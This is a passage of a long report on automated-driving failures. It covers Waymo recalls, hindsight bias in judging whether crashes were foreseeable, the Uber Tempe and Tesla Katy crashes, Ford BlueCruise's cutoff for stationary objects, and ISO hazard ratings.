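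| Utility pole | 1 | 672 | Estimate of damage; map | Software and map, within 16 days | Waymo |
| Gates and chains | 16 | 1,212 | Detection or response | Software, by December 2024 | Waymo |
| Stopped school buses | 12 citations | 3,067 | Decision to move off | Software, by November 2025 | Waymo |
| Flooded roads | 1 | 3,791 | Decision not to stop | Weather and map limits; final repair pending in May 2026 | Waymo |
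| Freeway work zones, spring 2026 | 13 | 3,871 | Recognition, priorities or both | Software and operating changes, June 2026 | Waymo |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | Entering and staying in closed lanes | No freeway trips; final repair pending | AutoSpies |
| Officer directing traffic | 1 | 4,488 | Response once the officer was hidden | Software, by November 2026 | AutoSpies |

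### Repairing one scene or a whole class

To fix how a car handles a single scene, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data in simulation and change the software until the car behaves correctly. They also check that the change hasn't made other scenes worse. The process can take days, and every car then gets the fix.

To fix a class of failures, engineers must first decide what can vary between scenes. NHTSA's request to Waymo about school buses covered four situations: the bus preparing to load or unload, loading or unloading, finishing, and having its stop arm out at any time. Combining these with three directions of approach, three lighting conditions, and the presence or absence of a vehicle that hides the children would give 72 scenes. A car that has learned to wait behind the bus may still fail when it approaches from a side street.

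Closed freeway lanes suit this kind of testing well because the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* contains standard layouts of signs and cones for American roadwork, which engineers can use as a starting list. They would need to add to it, since crews depart from the diagrams and police often close a lane with only a patrol car.

The earlier failure rate can also be used to estimate how much trouble-free driving would show that a repair had worked. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, a stretch three times the average interval between them has only a 5 percent chance of passing without one. At 1.5 violations a week, two clean weeks would be good evidence of improvement. At 16 gate and chain collisions in two years, it would take about four and a half months. Waymo had driven about 10 million driverless miles when it reported the towed pickup, so it would have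 needed roughly 30 million more without a repeat. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one encounter, and a developer has to create tests for a scene that rare because ordinary driving takes too long to show whether a repair worked.

Quick repairs make sense because nobody can list every class in advance, and waiting for a complete list leaves a known fault on the road. The danger is treating each failure as a one-off. Cruise (2022) called an earlier prediction failure a "singular incident" and released an update that improved its predictions, then used "singular" again for the bus crash the following year. Baron reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta school-bus incident an "edge case" at a conference in the autumn of 2025. That October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found a cause in the software, and on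 October 30 the company decided on an urgent update.

Unlike software fixes, operating limits can protect against a whole class of hazards before the software can handle any of them. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway work zone. Partial limits are less reliable. Waymo's narrower restriction of November 6 failed within three days. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo excluded roads and weather with a raised risk of flooding, but this depends on accurate forecasts and maps. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend the flood report because it contained no final remedy.

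Waymo defends itself largely by pointing to outcomes. The recalled pickup, pole, gate, school-bus, flood and freeway failures caused no reported injuries, while the company was providing hundreds of thousands of trips a week. Waymo also maintains that its cars crash less often than human drivers, and it describes the encounter with the towed pickup as exceptionally rare. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes a company statement that called the recent freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents".

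The absence of injuries is meaningful evidence about the danger of the failures involving the gates and the pole, where the cars hit objects and caused only damage. It is much weaker evidence for school buses and work zones. The cars hit nothing in those cases, but a collision could injure a child stepping out, or a worker behind the cones if the car is moving at freeway speed.

Waymo also responded to some problems faster than others. It began installing the pickup repair nine days after the collisions, but took far longer with gates and chains. Its recalls are voluntary only in the sense that NHTSA didn't order them. In several of the reports, Waymo says it filed to fulfill its legal obligations to notify the agency.

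Waymo appears so often in this record partly because it drives far more than its competitors. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox now run driverless vehicles too, and NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The newspaper didn't report what prompted the investigation. A patch to Waymo's software doesn't help those fleets, but their engineers could use a published set of school-bus or lane-closure tests before their own cars encounter the same scenes.

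## Were these crashes foreseeable, or do they only look so afterwards?

Anyone who searches for a warning after a crash already knows what to look for. Manuals warn about dozens of conditions, and researchers have written about many more, so some earlier text will fit almost any crash. A manufacturer can object that finding a match therefore proves very little. Before the crash, nothing showed that the sentence about stationary vehicles would matter more than the many others.

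### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Psychologists have measured this effect for half a century. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the real one, whether or not it was.

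In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who hadn't. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The students read in the passage that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who didn't know the outcome and 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkas had won. A manual's warning about stationary vehicles probably also seems more important after a car has hit one.

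Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. The average gap was still 9.2 points. In the third experiment, he asked students to guess how others who hadn't known the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator judging what an engineer should have expected faces much the same task.

Hindsight bias is real but moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between the estimates of people who knew the outcome and those of people who didn't. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, and attempts to reduce it made no measurable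 difference. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect than the meta-analysis did. An online record of replications of Fischhoff (1975) lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. One large successful replication and dozens of earlier studies outweigh those failures, but the failures are a reason not to treat 10.8 points as a constant.

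### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a situation much closer to a crash investigation. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

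One group heard this as a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard it as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The evidence was nearly identical. Both versions included a memo that listed flooding alongside car accidents and boat collisions as hazards of the bridge, much as a car manual lists fog alongside glare. Both also included records showing that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

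Before the flood, 6 of 25 students (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. After it, 29 of 51 (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge had warned roughly half of the second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference. Of the students who received them, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

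The students decided alone, whereas juries deliberate, and a trial invites blame in a way that a hearing doesn't. The experiment also doesn't prove that the first group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the chance of something that has never happened, which would be a bias of foresight. Engineers could make the same mistake when no crash is on record.

*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, a 2023 paper in *Cognition*, supports the main result. In its ten experiments, 2,043 people thought harm had been more probable, and the person responsible more negligent, when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral. It's less clear how much training protects against this. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes researchers who considered the earlier evidence on professional judges "sparse and mixed".

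### What a warning on a list predicts

The objection also has a statistical side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carmaker lists 200 limitations in its manual and that five of them cause crashes within three years. After each crash, a reporter can find the matching line, which makes the crash look predictable, while the other 195 lines go unreported. But a limitation picked at random beforehand had only a 2.5 percent chance of causing a crash. Padding the list to 1,000 lines would let it match more crashes and make each line a worse predictor.

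A fatal crash raises the estimated risk of the condition that caused it, because that condition is now more likely to be a serious one. Suppose that 8 of the 200 conditions are serious, each with a 50 percent chance of causing a crash in three years, and that the other 192 each have a 1 in 192 chance. The serious conditions then account for four of the five expected crashes, so when a condition causes a fatal crash, there is an 80 percent chance that it is a serious one. If nobody changes anything, the chance that it causes another crash in the next three years is 0.8 × 50 percent + 0.2 × 0.5 percent, or about 40 percent. That is 16 times the 2.5 percent estimate based only on the condition being listed.

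The size of the jump depends on how unequal the conditions are. All three rows below are invented, and each gives an average of five crashes from 200 conditions.

| Conditions on the list | Chance of a crash, from the listing alone | Chance of another, after one crash |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 at 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 40 at 10%, 160 at about 0.6% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 8 at 50%, 192 at about 0.5% | 2.5% | 40% |

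Real triggering conditions probably differ widely in how reliably they cause failures. A cruise control that ignores stopped vehicles above a set speed will do so every time, while a camera may work in most drizzle. An investigation can also reveal why a system failed, which is more informative than the crash alone. After the 2016 Williston crash, the public record showed that Tesla hadn't designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic. That was enough to count a crossing trailer among the serious conditions without waiting for a second crash.

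### Counting encounters as well as crashes

Crash counts can mislead because cars meet some conditions far more often than others. Suppose a fleet drives into low sun 10 million times and crashes five times, and meets a trailer across its lane 2,000 times and crashes once. Low sun has caused five times as many crashes, but each encounter with a trailer was 1,000 times as likely to end in one. An engineer needs the expected number of crashes to decide which repair would save more lives, and the crash rate per encounter to find out what the system can't handle.

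A single crash gives only a rough estimate of that rate. With one crash in 2,000 encounters, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 360 to 1 in 79,000. A manufacturer can fairly point this out after a first crash, but it should then be willing to publish the number of encounters, because nobody else can narrow the range without it.

A driver-assistance system can also fail often but rarely crash, because drivers correct most of its failures. If the system misses every trailer and drivers correct all but one miss in 2,000, there is one crash per 2,000 trailers. A system that misses only one trailer in 100 has the same crash rate if its drivers fail to correct one miss in 20. Telling the two systems apart requires counting how often drivers had to brake because the car didn't, and usually only the developer has the recordings.

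### The Tesla that hit a house in Texas

Even a correct count of crashes can mislead if some of them had another cause. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on where a residential street in Katy, Texas, ends at a junction, and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but a federal investigation suggests it wasn't to blame, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

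NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the preliminary report of July 15, states that the driver had engaged the FSD software. But the car's data indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

Tesla's account had been much the same from the start. Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, wrote that the driver had floored the pedal and kept it pressed even after the impact (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day, ABC13 Houston's *No evidence of mechanical malfunction found after Tesla crash that killed grandmother* (2026) reported that the sheriff's office had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction.

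It was reasonable to suspect the software in the Katy crash. The Associated Press counted 46 special NHTSA investigations in the past decade of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology, and people had died in more than a dozen of those crashes. But that count includes the Katy crash, and it partly reflects suspicion, because NHTSA opens these investigations when automation may have been involved.

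The Katy crash happened about twenty minutes before sunset, but the car was heading east, so the sun was behind it. Someone could still easily have matched the crash to the warning in Tesla's manuals that direct sunlight can interfere with the cameras. If the pedal data had been lost, as the sensor data was in the San Antonio crash, some people might still be citing Katy as a glare crash.

The pedal finding is incomplete too, because it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the accelerator, and in July NTSB had yet to determine the probable cause. When the board published its preliminary report on another fatal Tesla crash in Texas, it warned against drawing any conclusions about the cause from that report (NTSB, 2021). The same caution applies to early explanations that favor the manufacturer.

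### Tests that resist hindsight

Some checks reduce the effect of hindsight without relying on anyone's ability to ignore what they know.

The simplest safeguard against hindsight is to use only documents dated before the crash, in the edition that existed then. An investigator could still pick out the one line that matches the crash, so they also have to count the listed conditions that caused no crash over the same period. A warning from a list of five conditions, three of which led to crashes, is far better evidence that the crash was foreseeable than a warning from a list of 200.

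A harder test is to give the full list of conditions, in random order, to people who don't know which ones caused crashes, and have them choose the ten most dangerous. If five of 200 conditions later caused crashes, ten random choices would include an average of 0.25 of those five. If the panel chose four of them, that would be strong evidence that engineers could have identified the serious conditions in advance.

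Finding such a panel would be difficult, because most automotive engineers have heard about Teslas hitting trailers. A rating that the developer's own engineers recorded before the crash would be a good substitute, if an investigator can get it. Otherwise, assessors can at least write down reasons why the crash might not have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the earlier studies that reduced hindsight bias made people state such reasons, whereas their own jury instruction only asked people to think of them.

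The last test is whether a precaution was reasonable at the time, because even a well-founded warning doesn't show that the developer should have acted. American courts often use a rule from Judge Learned Hand, which Kamin and Rachlinski built into their experiment. A precaution is due if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*. Suppose a crash costs $10 million and restricting the system in one listed condition costs $1 million over three years. If the condition has only been listed, the probability of a crash is 2.5 percent, so the expected loss is $250,000 and the restriction isn't worth it. Restricting all 200 conditions would cost $200 million to prevent $50 million of harm. After one fatal crash, the probability is 40 percent, so the expected loss is $4 million and the restriction is clearly worthwhile.

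### The second trailer and the first towed pickup

By these tests, there is a strong case that the 2019 Delray Beach crash, the second under a crossing trailer, was foreseeable. NHTSA's statement about crossing-path collisions and NTSB's full report on Williston had both come out in 2017. There were also few competing warnings by then. Tesla's manual listed many limitations, but federal investigations of Autopilot crashes had involved only a handful of scenes, the first of which was a trailer across the road.

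A panel that didn't know about the crashes would probably have rated this condition near the top, because its members would have read that the car didn't brake for crossing traffic, that owners could use the system at highway speed on roads with intersections, and that a collision could take off the roof. This is a guess, and anyone who makes it now knows about both crashes.

Blocking Autosteer on roads with intersections also looks like a reasonable precaution, since it would mainly have prevented uses that Tesla's manual already told owners to avoid. Tesla could argue that a crash was unlikely because trailers cross in front of its cars all the time without a crash, nearly three years passed between the two crashes, and a truck driver had failed to yield in each. That argument is good for any given trip but much weaker for a growing fleet over several years, where even a rare event becomes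 likely. The restriction might not have saved the driver at Delray Beach, however, since he had switched Autosteer on less than ten seconds before the impact.

The case for foreseeability is much weaker for the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in December 2023. The closest earlier document was Cruise's recall report on the bus, which described a different error. Calling the pickup foreseeable requires widening the class to something like "joined vehicles that move unexpectedly". That class would also include boat trailers, logging trucks, farm equipment, parade floats and cars on dollies, most of which had caused Waymo no reported trouble.

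A panel working in November 2023 would probably not have chosen a pickup towed backwards with its front wheels turned. Keeping a wider gap from anything on tow would have been one easy precaution, but the public record gave Waymo little reason to take it for towed vehicles and not for every other odd object on the list. The second collision came only minutes after the first, before engineers could have learned much from it, so it doesn't strengthen the case for foreseeability.

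### First crashes and repeats

The two cases differ mainly in what had already happened. Until the Williston crash, nobody had the information Tesla would have needed to predict that a particular line in a manual would matter. Tesla had that information by the time of Delray Beach, so using the outcome of the first crash to judge the company over the second isn't hindsight bias.

Fischhoff conceded something similar in 1975. He imagined a judge who had seen four wars just like the one in his passage, two of which the Gurkas had won. After hearing of another Gurka victory, the judge could properly put their chances above 50 percent. Fischhoff thought such a change would clearly be justified for well-defined, recurring events, but found it hard to say whether it was justified for unique ones. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, goes further, treating even a single outcome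 as possible evidence of how probable it had been. It criticizes courts for never having considered this systematically.

The measured size of hindsight bias also limits how much it can explain. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and in the most extreme comparison it multiplied them by 3.5. Even a 3.5-fold increase in the odds would make a 2.5 percent risk look like only about 8 percent. This is a rough guide, because none of his outcomes started below 6 percent and unlikely outcomes gained the most. Still, if a risk looks like 40 percent after a crash, halving the odds to correct for the bias leaves 25 percent, which would be enough to justify the restriction in the cost example.

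The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a first crash was foreseeable. But a first crash can be foreseeable if the developer had specified the behavior that led to it. Ford had no BlueCruise crash of this kind on record before San Antonio, but it had chosen its cruise control's cutoff for stationary vehicles. Even without hindsight, one can see that a car with that cutoff may hit a stopped vehicle if the driver isn't looking and emergency braking also fails, although it was uncertain how often these conditions would occur together.

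Hindsight can still bias claims about repeats by influencing which conditions are counted as the same. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains are easy to group because the objects were so alike. The nine Tesla crashes in NHTSA's visibility investigation are harder to group because glare, fog and dust affect a camera in different ways. Treating them as one condition makes the record of repeats look longer, but it also increases the number of safe encounters that must be counted, since a fair comparison has to define the condition the same way for crashes and safe encounters.

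## Why did safety analyses miss these conditions or accept them?

A car can fail on a foreseeable condition because its engineers never considered the condition, or because they considered it and released the car anyway. The public record documents an example of each well. Uber's test software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was doing so in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Ford's engineers knew that there can be stopped vehicles on a highway and deliberately designed cruise control to ignore them above a set speed.

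### How engineers look for triggering conditions

Chemical engineers developed one of the oldest search methods in the 1960s. A team combines something the system has to do, such as "detect the vehicle ahead", with guide words like *no*, *late* and *other than*. For "late", the team asks what could delay detection, and someone may suggest darkness, or a van that hides a stopped car until the van changes lanes.

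Engineers also combine road layouts, weather and objects from catalogs into test scenes. Test drives may reveal conditions that nobody suggested in meetings, and complaints and crash reports reveal others once cars are on sale.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that ISO 21448 then calls for engineers to reduce the risk from each condition until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

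Each search method can fail. Guide words work only on functions already in the requirements, and the results depend on who takes part in the analysis.

Engineers can't test every combination of the factors in a catalog, because twenty factors with five values each give about 95 trillion complete scenes. They can cover every pair of values with a few dozen tests, but the Philadelphia crash combined at least five factors: a stationary car, darkness, highway speed, a curve and another car swerving away. There are about 48 million ways to choose five factors and their values, and covering them all takes at least 3,125 tests. A simulator can run that many, but it can't test a value that nobody put in the catalog, such as a pickup towed backwards with its front wheels turned.

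Test drives are a poor way to find rare conditions if there are many of them. Suppose 1,000 different conditions would each cause a failure once in 100 million miles. Together they would cause one failure every 100,000 miles, but a 10-million-mile test program would come across only about 95 of them. If engineers made the cars handle all 95, the cars would still fail about once every 110,000 miles. The safety engineer Philip Koopman made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018).

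Field data can fail to reveal problems when the company doesn't collect the right information. In November 2021, Ford (2021) answered questions from NHTSA, which was investigating Tesla and wanted to compare it with other makers. Ford reported no crashes resulting from Level 2 use among more than 1.3 million vehicles, and thought its more conservative design was a main reason. But it wrote that the data its cars routinely sent back weren't enough to identify such crashes, and that the cars didn't record miles driven with the system on. It looked for crashes mainly in lawsuits, complaints, field reports and the media. It had no specific set of safety metrics for cars in the field and judged each concern case by case.

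Finding no crashes this way is weak evidence that there were none. NTSB later found that Ford had reported 17 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA by around the time of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. Ford had learned of only one of them from data the car sent, and that car was being used to test a system still in development. Ford heard about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB's investigators asked for details.

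These limits largely explain why two Waymos hit the same towed pickup, but they don't explain a failure to stop for a stationary vehicle, a scenario that safety organizations had included in their standard tests for about a decade.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber was using the SUV to test its automated driving software, and the test operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The NTSB reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

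| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
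| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was roughly 360 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It calculated speed and direction by comparing successive positions, so without that record it treated her as stationary, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

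Uber's software also used an object's label to predict where it would go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it, and it assigned pedestrians in a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It did not assign that goal to pedestrians anywhere else, so even a correct label might not have produced a correct prediction.

When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber worried that false alarms would make the SUV brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily, so the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gently.

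The pause probably didn't determine whether the SUV hit her, though it attracted much of the attention. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was a little over 70 feet away, and an SUV braking at 0.7 g needs nearly 90 feet to stop from 43 mph. Immediate braking could have reduced the impact speed. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labeled her a bicycle, she was about 165 feet away. If the software had correctly predicted her path then, the SUV would have had enough room to stop.

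A team using guide words would have had little trouble finding this condition, because applying *other than* to "a pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk" produces it. The scene also wasn't rare, since NHTSA's crash statistics for those years show that more than two-thirds of American pedestrian deaths happened away from intersections.

The NTSB mainly blamed the operator's inattention, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time. In Uber's defense, this was a development vehicle, and companies test those with an operator because they expect gaps in the software. Someone at Uber may have noticed this gap and left it for a later release. The published findings don't rule that out, but they fit an oversight better.

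Uber knew that the one-second pause would delay braking for real hazards as well as false alarms, and it accepted the delay because a person was supposed to be watching.

### Searching by machine

Researchers have built programs that search for failures far faster than people can. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran an industrial vision-based driving system in simulation and trained a classifier on the results to find where failures clustered. The program then generated more tests in those regions and found 78 percent more distinct critical scenes than a standard evolutionary search. It also described the combinations of conditions that tended to produce failures, which is close to a list of triggering conditions.

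In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around a car to behave dangerously at critical moments, and left uneventful driving out of the training data. This made estimating the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Because the method varies what other drivers do, it would be good at showing that a planner reacts badly to a sudden lane change, but it wouldn't show that low sun can blind a camera.

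Hodge and colleagues generate test scenes with language models small enough to run on a laptop. One model writes the scenes from the system's requirements and a description of its environment. Another critiques them, and a simulator runs the improved versions. The program uses the scores to choose between writing similar scenes and trying something new. At the end, it groups the failures to identify what triggered them. The team reports that this method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods did.

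All these programs search a space that somebody has defined. In their review of 51 papers on ISO 21448, Patel and colleagues describe a method that tests combinations of factors but still relies on experts to choose the factors. If Uber had simulated only pedestrians who cross at crosswalks, the search could have run for a year without producing Herzberg's path. A language model might do better because its training text describes people crossing in other places, but it starts from the same requirements document, which left those crossings out.

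Crash reports are one source of conditions that a developer may not have considered. Hodge and colleagues mention a program that turns crash reports and road diagrams into dangerous test scenes. With such a program, every other company could test its software against the conditions in an NTSB report on one company's crash, though only after that first crash has happened.

### Rating the same stopped vehicle twice

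After engineers list a hazard, they decide how much it matters, which under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, means rating it on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (almost every drive). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm).

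If no value is zero, engineers can get the rating by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, the most demanding safety level, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A total of 6 or less gives QM, for "quality management", meaning the hazard needs no special safety measures. ISO 21448 doesn't use these letters, but engineers often borrow the scales to assess weaknesses that don't involve a fault.

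Suppose a Level 2 car approaches a stationary vehicle at 74 mph and doesn't brake. The classes below are illustrative.

| | Assuming an attentive driver | Assuming a driver who looks away |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E2, a few times a year | E2, a few times a year |
| Controllability | C1, at least 99% avoid the harm | C3, fewer than 90% avoid it |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Rating | QM | B |

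The car and the road are the same across the columns, so only the assumption about the driver determines whether the hazard needs special safety measures. Assuming an attentive driver has some basis, since the Honda in San Antonio would have been in view for about 12 seconds.

In a 2019 Ford study, 10 percent of people didn't respond to the initial warnings when a simulated event required them to take the wheel, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. That rate is right at the border between C2 and C3 on the ISO scale. Some of those drivers may have responded to later warnings, and Ford said it improved the displays and messages before launch. But the study tested how people respond to warnings, and a cruise control that doesn't respond to a stopped car gives none.

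The scales also rate exposure for a single driver, so a hazard can look negligible even when it is almost certain to cause a crash somewhere in a fleet. NHTSA's BlueCruise investigation covers 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es. If each met one stationary vehicle a year at highway speed with the system on, and drivers failed to brake only once in 10,000 times, there would still be about 13 crashes a year. That failure rate is a hundredth of what C1 allows. NHTSA had found only four crashes of BlueCruise Mach-Es into stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects by January 2025, so either these encounters must be rarer or drivers must handle them better than this example assumes.

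### Ford's choice to ignore stopped vehicles

When NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation on January 17, 2025, it confirmed that Ford had designed the cruise control "to inhibit any response to reported stationary objects" at 62 mph or above. NTSB gives the threshold as above 65 mph.

Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. The cutoff therefore doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a stop in front of the Ford, which makes the gap even harder for owners to discover.

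According to NTSB, Ford's reason was the risk of braking suddenly for a sign or a bridge. Ford's representatives added that the system is more likely to select the wrong target at long range, and that higher speeds require longer ranges.

The geometry supports them. Cruise control normally brakes much more gently than AEB. At 0.3 g, with brakes that take a fifth of a second to build up, it needs about 240 feet to stop from 45 mph but about 630 feet from 74 mph. A sign 15 feet higher than the radar is 3.6 degrees above it at 240 feet but only 1.4 degrees above it at 630 feet. At the higher speed, the radar therefore has to distinguish the sign from a car on the road at a distance where the two are harder to tell apart.

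This is a sound reason for not trusting a distant radar echo, but it is hard to reconcile with what Ford told NHTSA in 2021. Asked how its systems detect emergency vehicles in low light, Ford replied that darkness affects the camera but not the radar, and that radar made it "unnecessary" to detect flashing lights. In Philadelphia, though, probably only the radar detected the stopped Elantra, and that wasn't enough for AEB to brake. Ford relied on radar to compensate for the camera at night, but its system discounted radar when the object was stationary. Each decision is defensible alone, but together they left a stopped car on a dark highway with very little protection.

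Ford also omitted a simple precaution: requiring AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is. AEB was the only backup above the cutoff, yet NTSB found that drivers could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise. This made no difference in San Antonio, where AEB was on, but NTSB has since recommended that Ford add the requirement.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asks Ford what engineering justification it has for any speed threshold and what other approaches it considered. The answers could show whether Ford compared the cutoff with a lower top speed or with a warning to the driver. Ford (2025) confirmed in September that it had responded on August 6, but its covering letter doesn't give the reasons for the cutoff.

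Ford's general defense is again that the driver must pay attention. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told regulators its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention.

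Much depends on that condition, and the evidence for a benefit is thin. NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared Nissans and BMWs with and without Level 2 systems and found no reduction in crashes beyond what features such as AEB already provided. The study didn't include Fords, but if its result holds for them, Ford accepted the risk of hitting stopped vehicles mainly in exchange for convenience.

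### Why a sensitive system brakes for nothing

The concern about false braking follows from how rare real obstacles are. Let *b* be the share of stationary detections that are real obstacles in the car's lane, *h* the share of real obstacles that make the car brake, and *f* the share of harmless objects that do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is a real obstacle when the car brakes is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

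Suppose one detection in 1,000 is a real obstacle and engineers can choose between two settings. All inputs in this table are invented.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles that cause braking | 99% | 60% |
| Harmless objects that cause braking | 5% | 0.01% |
| Justified braking, per million detections | 990 | 600 |
| False braking, per million detections | 49,950 | 100 |
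| Real obstacles missed, per million detections | 10 | 400 |
| Chance that braking is justified | 1.9% | 86% |

The sensitive setting detects nearly everything, but it brakes falsely about 50 times for every real obstacle, which few owners would tolerate. The strict setting is pleasant to drive with but misses 40 percent of the obstacles. Ford's cruise control goes further than the strict setting. Above its cutoff, it does not brake for stationary objects at all, so it avoids false braking for them but also fails to brake when it should.

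A better sensor improves both columns. With a given sensor, the right setting depends on how much harm each error does, and here the assumption about the driver matters again. Let *F* be the average harm from braking for nothing, *M* the harm from hitting a real obstacle, and *d* the chance that the driver fails to brake when the car doesn't. If an object has probability *p* of being real, braking does less harm on average when

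*p* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Suppose that hitting an obstacle is 10,000 times as harmful as one episode of false braking. If drivers fail to react to one obstacle in 1,000, the car should brake only when *p* is above about 9 percent. If they fail to react to one in 20, it should brake whenever *p* is above 0.2 percent. The sensitive setting, at 1.9 percent, brakes far too readily for the first group of drivers but is well justified for the second.

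Engineers who overestimate drivers therefore rate the hazard too low and set the threshold for braking too high. If the driver isn't watching at all, *d* is close to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.01 percent. This matters for future systems. Noble reported in April 2026, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, that carmakers were pressing ahead with systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road.

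A car could also sound a warning or ease off the accelerator when its confidence is low, and brake hard only when its confidence rises. Ford's collision warning already needed less certainty than its AEB. Too many warnings would teach drivers to ignore them, but a false warning does much less harm than false braking, so it makes sense to warn at a lower probability.

### The pressure against false braking

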